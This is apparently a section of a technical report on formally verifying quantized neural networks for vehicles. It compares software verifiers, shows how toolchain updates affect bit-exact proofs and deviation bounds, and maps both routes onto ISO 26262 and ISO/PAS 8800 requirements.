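One way to avoid the gap between file and program is to verify the program. The code can behave differently from the formula even for very simple functions. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it never decreases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

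Manino and colleagues converted neural networks and their components into C programs and wrote 912 verification tasks, about half with a true property and half with a false one. They knew the correct answer to most tasks in advance because they had either built the task around a known answer or tried every possible 32-bit input. They gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time for each task.

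| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |

PeSCo's ten wrong answers were false proofs that faulty programs were correct, the kind of error a safety case most needs to exclude. CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer reported bugs that do not exist, which wastes an engineer's time but does not put an unsafe network on the road. ESBMC had the most correct answers among the tools without errors. Manino and colleagues are involved in its development but say they treated it as an outside tool.

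Many of the false alarms came from tasks that call C's mathematical library functions, such as the exponential. C does not fully specify how these functions round, so a verifier needs their source code or must assume how they round. When Manino and colleagues added an explicit implementation of the library, the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka almost disappeared. An int8 network with ReLUs doesn't call these functions, so it avoids this source of error.

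Size is a harder limit. The average verifier correctly solved 42% of the tasks about single layers, which had between two and ten inputs, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. No verifier solved any of the 35 tasks about networks that estimate how a physical system will evolve. In a group of tasks with small residual networks, most that ESBMC solved had layers of only four neurons. Manino and colleagues also cite work in which software verifiers could not prove that two matrix-multiplication algorithms compute the same result once the arrays exceeded 10 × 10 × 10. That makes it difficult to verify a simple version of a layer and then prove the optimized version equivalent.

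The study contains no int8 programs, so it provides little evidence of how these tools would handle integer code. Exact integer sums may help them, but integer code still has the many clamps that made bit-vector formulas hard to solve. Verifying C code also leaves a different gap between the proof and the car. As with QNNVerifier, the proof covers the car only if the vehicle runs that program, and the compiler must also translate it correctly.

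Results also depend on the verifier's version. When Manino and colleagues ran the annual competition versions of ESBMC on the same tasks, the versions from around 2022 and 2023 produced many false proofs because one of the proof methods was implemented incorrectly. An earlier edition of the benchmark had exposed the bug. Wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks, up from 162, but gave ten wrong verdicts. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 114 tasks.

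## Toolchain changes and what automotive safety standards ask for

Both kinds of proof apply to only one version of a network, and versions change often. According to Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, an article from an automotive chipmaker, improved models become available every few months, and some carmakers send them to vehicles over the air. Between model updates, engineers may install a new converter or compiler, or change the calibration data the converter uses to pick its scales. After each change, they need to know which proofs still hold and how much work it takes to repeat the others.

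Horizon's *Deployment Consistency Analysis*, written by a maker of chips for cars, shows where changes can enter. In Horizon's toolchain, every step writes its own file:

| File after the step | What the step does | Change in the results that Horizon expects |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized float model | merges, removes and reorders operators | none |
| Calibrated model | simulates rounding to the chosen bit widths | some quantization error, always |
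| PTQ model | converts look-up tables to fixed-point numbers | possibly more error |
| Quantized model | converts the whole network to fixed-point numbers | possibly more error |
| Executable | compiles the network for the chip | none for integer operators |

A bit-exact proof applies to the quantized model, whereas a deviation bound has to cover every change made between the original network and the quantized model. Both routes also depend on the compiler, because the car runs the executable it produces.

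The "none" in the first row can be slightly inaccurate. If the optimizer merges a weight of 0.7 with a later scaling by 1.3, it stores 0.91, which has no exact 32-bit representation, so the optimized network differs very slightly from the original. A deviation bound includes this error only if it starts at the original file rather than the optimized one.

The last row holds only for integer operators. If the network contains floating-point operators, Horizon does not expect the executable to match the quantized model bit for bit, because a PC and the chip may compute in a different order. Switching chips within the same family can also matter, because the last high-precision operator outputs 32-bit integers on some chips and floating-point numbers on others.

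### What survives a change

A bit-exact proof holds for one set of integers and one rounding rule. If a new compiler version only schedules the same operations differently, every output bit stays the same and the proof still holds. Engineers can check part of this by comparing the old and new integer model files, which must have identical weights, biases, multipliers, shifts and zero points. If a single weight changes from −73 to −72, the network is different and the solver has to start again.

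The margin proof depends only on the idealized model and holds as long as nobody changes that model. The deviation bound depends on these integers, so the engineers have to recompute it and check that it is still smaller than the margin.

| Change | Bit-exact proof | Margin proof | Deviation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompilation, same output bits | holds | holds | holds |
| New rounding rule on the chip | repeat, unless the formula allowed for it | holds | repeat, unless the bound allowed for it |
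| New calibration data | repeat | holds | repeat |
| New converter, different integers | repeat | holds if the idealized model is the trained network | repeat |
| Retraining | repeat | repeat | repeat |

If the idealized model uses the converter's rounded weights instead, a new converter can void the margin proof as well.

The brake score illustrates this over several updates. Its idealized model has a proven margin of 0.05. If the converter at first rounds only the weights, to multiples of 1/16, the integer score deviates from the idealized score by at most 0.0125, so it is at least 0.0375.

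Now a new converter release also rounds the score to multiples of 1/32. This adds an error of up to half a step, or 0.0156, which raises the error bound to 0.0281. The engineers round this up to 0.03. The trained weights are still 0.7 and −0.4, so the margin is still 0.05. The integer score is therefore at least 0.02, and the requirement holds without a new proof about the idealized model.

Next, the team replaces the calibration data. The largest x1 in the new data is 0.955, so the converter ends the input encoding at that value. When the detector reports 1.00, the chip computes with 0.955, which lowers the score by up to another 0.031. The bound rises to 0.059, or 0.06 after rounding up, which exceeds the margin, so the argument fails.

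The network may still be safe, and in this example it is. Clamping affects only inputs with x1 above 0.955, where the idealized score is at least 0.7·0.955 − 0.4·0.75 = 0.3685. The bound of 0.03 still applies to all other inputs, so splitting the region at x1 = 0.955 restores the proof. If splitting had not helped, the engineers could have verified the integer model directly or gone back to the old calibration data. They would have had to redo a bit-exact proof after each update, but it would have succeeded both times, because the lowest score across all three versions is 0.0625.

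The idealized route can save a lot of solver time. Suppose a function has 100 requirements, each takes 30 minutes of solver time on either route, and the team makes six toolchain updates and retrains twice in a year. The direct route needs eight full rounds, or 400 hours. The idealized route needs two rounds, or 100 hours, plus eight rounds of deviation bounds, which single-pass methods compute quickly. But the idealized route only helps if the bounds fit within the margins, which is doubtful for image classifiers. The direct route also takes little compute if the engineers have trained the network so that one interval pass proves each requirement, because they can then repeat that pass for every build.

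Retraining normally voids both proofs. Suppose it moves the weights from 0.7 and −0.4 to 0.68 and −0.42. The lowest idealized score falls from 0.05 to 0.34 − 0.315 = 0.025, so an error bound of 0.03, which was small enough before, is now too large. Light fine-tuning can be an exception. Rounded to sixteenths, the new weights become 0.6875 and −0.4375, and the new integer model differs from the old idealized model by at most 0.0125·1 + 0.0375·0.75 = 0.0406. This is less than the old margin of 0.05, so the old margin proof still covers the retrained network. Most retraining changes a network too much for this to work.

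### Comparing model and code under ISO 26262-6

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and it covers hazards caused by their malfunctions. It grades safety goals by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Part 6 (ISO, 2018) covers software and includes tables that list methods as highly recommended, recommended, or neither for each ASIL.

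One of these methods is back-to-back testing of a model against the code that implements it. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists it as recommended for ASIL A and B and highly recommended for C and D. In the procedure that Reactive Systems' *Use Cases* describes, a tool generates test cases from the model, runs them on the C code and flags every difference. Engineers can also compare an old version of a model with a new one this way, so it is a natural first check after a toolchain update.

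Back-to-back tests are not enough to prove that a neural network's generated code behaves like the model, although MathWorks, which makes software for building such models, says the tests make it possible to "prove" this for generated code. Suppose the model and the code show no difference on 10,000 camera frames picked at random from normal driving. With 95% confidence, they then differ on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such frames. At 30 frames per second, that could still mean a difference about every two minutes. If the differences occur mainly in rare situations, the test set may not include any of those situations.

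Horizon compares most stages by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity can be high even when the chosen class changes. If two classes have idealized scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and integer scores of 1.94 and 1.96, the cosine similarity is 0.9995, but the chosen class is different. Cosine similarity also ignores overall size, so it would be 1 even if every integer output were double the idealized one.

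A deviation bound covers every input in its region, including inputs nobody thought to test. For classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe their 2025 system as the first to formally guarantee that a quantized network's answers are consistent with the original's. Tests, however, run on the actual chip with its drivers and input processing, which neither kind of proof includes.

Part 6 mentions neither route. It lists formal verification as a method for software units, but recommends it less strongly than back-to-back testing. However, the rules for its tables of methods leave room for both routes. Where a table offers alternatives, engineers have to choose a suitable combination of methods, whether or not the table lists them. Where all entries of a table apply, engineers may replace a listed method with an unlisted one. In both cases they have to give a rationale that their choice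 meets the requirement. ISO adds in a note that the tables imply no bias for or against unlisted methods.

Engineers could therefore present a deviation bound as a stronger form of the back-to-back comparison. Keeping the tests would still be sensible, because a proof about the integer model cannot reveal a faulty device driver.

Part 6 also gives engineers reason to specify the integer arithmetic exactly, whichever route they take. Its criteria for choosing a modelling or programming language include an unambiguous definition. For every ASIL, it highly recommends language subsets, which among other things exclude constructs that different code generators or compilers may interpret differently. ISO wrote these rules for languages such as C, but different tools may also interpret a network file differently if it doesn't specify how to round ties.

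An automated build system could also repeat the proofs. Part 6 gives the example of a system that generates, compiles, analyses and tests the code, and produces comparable results after every change. Such a system could compute the new deviation bound for each build and stop the release if the bound exceeds the margin.

### Confidence in software tools under ISO 26262-8

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers supporting processes, including change management and confidence in software tools. Change management means working out which results a proposed change would affect before making it. For a neural network, the table of proofs above could be part of that analysis.

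For tools, the engineers make two judgements. *Tool impact* (TI) is about whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains, the tool gets TI1 if the engineers can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* (TD) expresses how confident they are that they would prevent or notice the malfunction: TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. Together, these determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

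| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool needs qualification at TCL2 or TCL3 but not at TCL1. The four accepted methods are confidence from earlier use, evaluation of the vendor's development process, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. According to Guo, part 8 highly recommends validation or development under a safety standard for ASIL D and TCL3.

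Siemens points out that the level depends on how engineers use a tool as well as on the tool itself. In Guo's example, a simulator has impact TI1 if engineers use it only for quick checks and later test everything on the hardware. If simulation replaces some of the hardware tests, its impact is TI2, although a study showing that the simulator and hardware are equivalent can support that use. Similarly, if engineers cite a proof from a verifier for the integer model as evidence, a wrong "proved" could let an unsafe network through, so the verifier's impact is TI2.

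The converter and the compiler can both change the network in the car, so they are TI2 as well. They may also come from different companies. STMicroelectronics, for example, supplies the integer routines for its own chips but leaves calibration mainly to Google's TensorFlow Lite converter, so an update from either company can change the network that runs on the chip.

Guo describes how engineers might lower a training tool's level without qualifying it. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the team might not notice that the tool has produced a bad model, so error detection is rated TD3 and the tool is classified TCL3. With far more images, Guo argues, error detection improves to TD1 and the tool needs no qualification. More images reveal frequent errors, but even a large test set could miss an error that matters only in a small part of the input region.

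A proof gives a stronger reason for TD1, at least for errors that violate the proven requirement. If the converter damages a weight so badly that the car fails to brake, the bit-exact proof of the converted network fails. The margin argument also fails, but only if the engineers compute its deviation bound from the integers the converter produced. A bound that assumes half a step of error per weight would not reveal the damage.

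The compiler runs after the step that the proofs describe, so engineers have to check its output on the chip. If they compare the chip with the float model, they have to tolerate quantization error, which can hide a small compiler error. AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology* therefore has engineers test the quantized model on an ordinary processor before they test it on the AI chip. Otherwise, if the chip's results differ from the float model's by 3%, they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from quantization and how much from the chip. If they compare the chip with an exact integer model instead, a single wrong bit shows an error.

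The engineers also have to justify confidence in the verifier. Most verifiers in this field are research tools, which usually have neither a long record of use nor development under a safety standard, so the obvious method is to validate them. However, each validation applies to only one version, and a later version can introduce new errors, as ESBMC's 2025 version did. A separate proof checker is a better safeguard because it would very probably expose a wrong "proved" result. This supports TD1 for the verifier, and the engineers only need to establish confidence in the much simpler checker.

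The same difficulty affects converters. Guo notes that many AI tools are open source and lack the quality control that qualification requires, though engineers can read the code and validate it themselves.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the coming editions

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is the first ISO document specifically about AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full International Standard exists. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a standard about functions that can be unsafe even when nothing is broken (ISO, 2024). ISO/PAS 8800 covers three sources of unsafe behaviour: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. For the brake network, these could be a network that misses a real obstacle because it was poorly trained, a converter that stores a wrong weight, and a memory bit that flips while the car is driving.

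A proof that the integer model meets its requirement is relevant to the first two. Ordinary versions of both proofs assume that the hardware works, so they don't cover the bit flip.

ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. Each project instead has to build its own *assurance argument*, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. Clauses 14 and 15 of the document are relevant to a toolchain change. Clause 14 includes regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, as well as re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the tools used to build AI models.

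No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions bit-exact verification or deviation bounds. The verification and validation clause has headings for testing the AI component and for virtual and physical tests, but none for formal proofs. According to its scope statement, the document does not focus on the details of specific AI methods such as deep neural networks. The nearest match is in an annex on development measures. In ISO's August 2024 draft, this annex has a section on the environment in which the network will run, with headings for optimizing parameters and for an "analysis for differences". A deviation bound would fit well there, but the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

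These standards are likely to change. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 part 6 in 2024, so it is still current, but has marked it for revision. ISO plans to start a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026 on a draft that would replace the 2018 edition of part 8. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would not appear before 2027 and named AI among the topics it needs to cover. ISO/PAS 8800 has been marked for revision since February 2026 and is due to become a series of International Standards. ISO registered the project for the first part, on definitions and concepts, on 7 October 2026. The second part, on general requirements, was at a preliminary stage in March.

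Outside the automotive field, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are drafting ISO/IEC 42119-3, which names formal methods, alongside testing, as one way of verifying AI systems. The standard could help a carmaker justify using a proof, but it would not settle which route to take.

### Each route in an assurance argument

An assurance argument for the brake requirement would consist of a few claims. For each claim, the engineers would need evidence and a check on the tool that produced the evidence.

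| Route | Claim | Evidence | Tool whose error would matter | Check on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The integer model meets the requirement | Bit-exact proof | Solver, and the program that writes its formula | Independent proof checker; comparing the formula's arithmetic with the integer model |
| Idealized | The idealized model keeps a margin of m | Margin proof | Verifier | Outward rounding or a checked proof |
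| Idealized | The integer model deviates by at most e, and e is below m | Deviation bound | Program that computes the bound | A second method; tests that search for a larger deviation |
| Both | The executable computes the integer model | Compiler qualification and tests on the chip | Compiler and runtime | Comparing every output bit on the chip |

The direct route needs fewer claims, so its argument is easier to review. But its first claim changes with almost every toolchain update, while the idealized route's margin claim stays the same until someone retrains the network. On the idealized route, a reviewer also has to check that the margin proof and the deviation bound use the same idealized model and input region.

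Back-to-back tests are useful in the third row, although they cannot establish e. A single deviation larger than e proves that the bound is wrong or that the chip does something the bound does not cover. For the int8 brake layer, one well-chosen input would reveal a chip that rounds down when the bound is based on rounding to nearest.

The workflows that Horizon and Guo describe rely on tests and contain no formal proof of either kind. The cruise control work of Teuber and colleagues is the research closest to a car, but it did not use int8 and was not a safety case for a production vehicle.

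The two routes can also miss different errors. Suppose a faulty converter stores the brake layer's second weight as −37 instead of −73. The lowest sum in the region rises from 1120 to 127·64 − 37·96 = 4576, so the requirement to brake still holds and a bit-exact proof succeeds. But evidence that the object is only a bridge now counts for about half as much as it should. At x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 1.0, which is outside the region, the idealized score is −0.12, which should not trigger braking, but the faulty version computes about 0.08 and brakes.

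The deviation bound would reveal this error. Within the region, the faulty score is up to 0.147 higher than the idealized one, far more than the margin of 0.05, so the symmetric argument fails and an engineer would look for the cause. A signed bound alone would not reveal the error, because a higher score only makes the braking requirement easier to meet. The direct route can also catch it if the engineers specify when the car must not brake.
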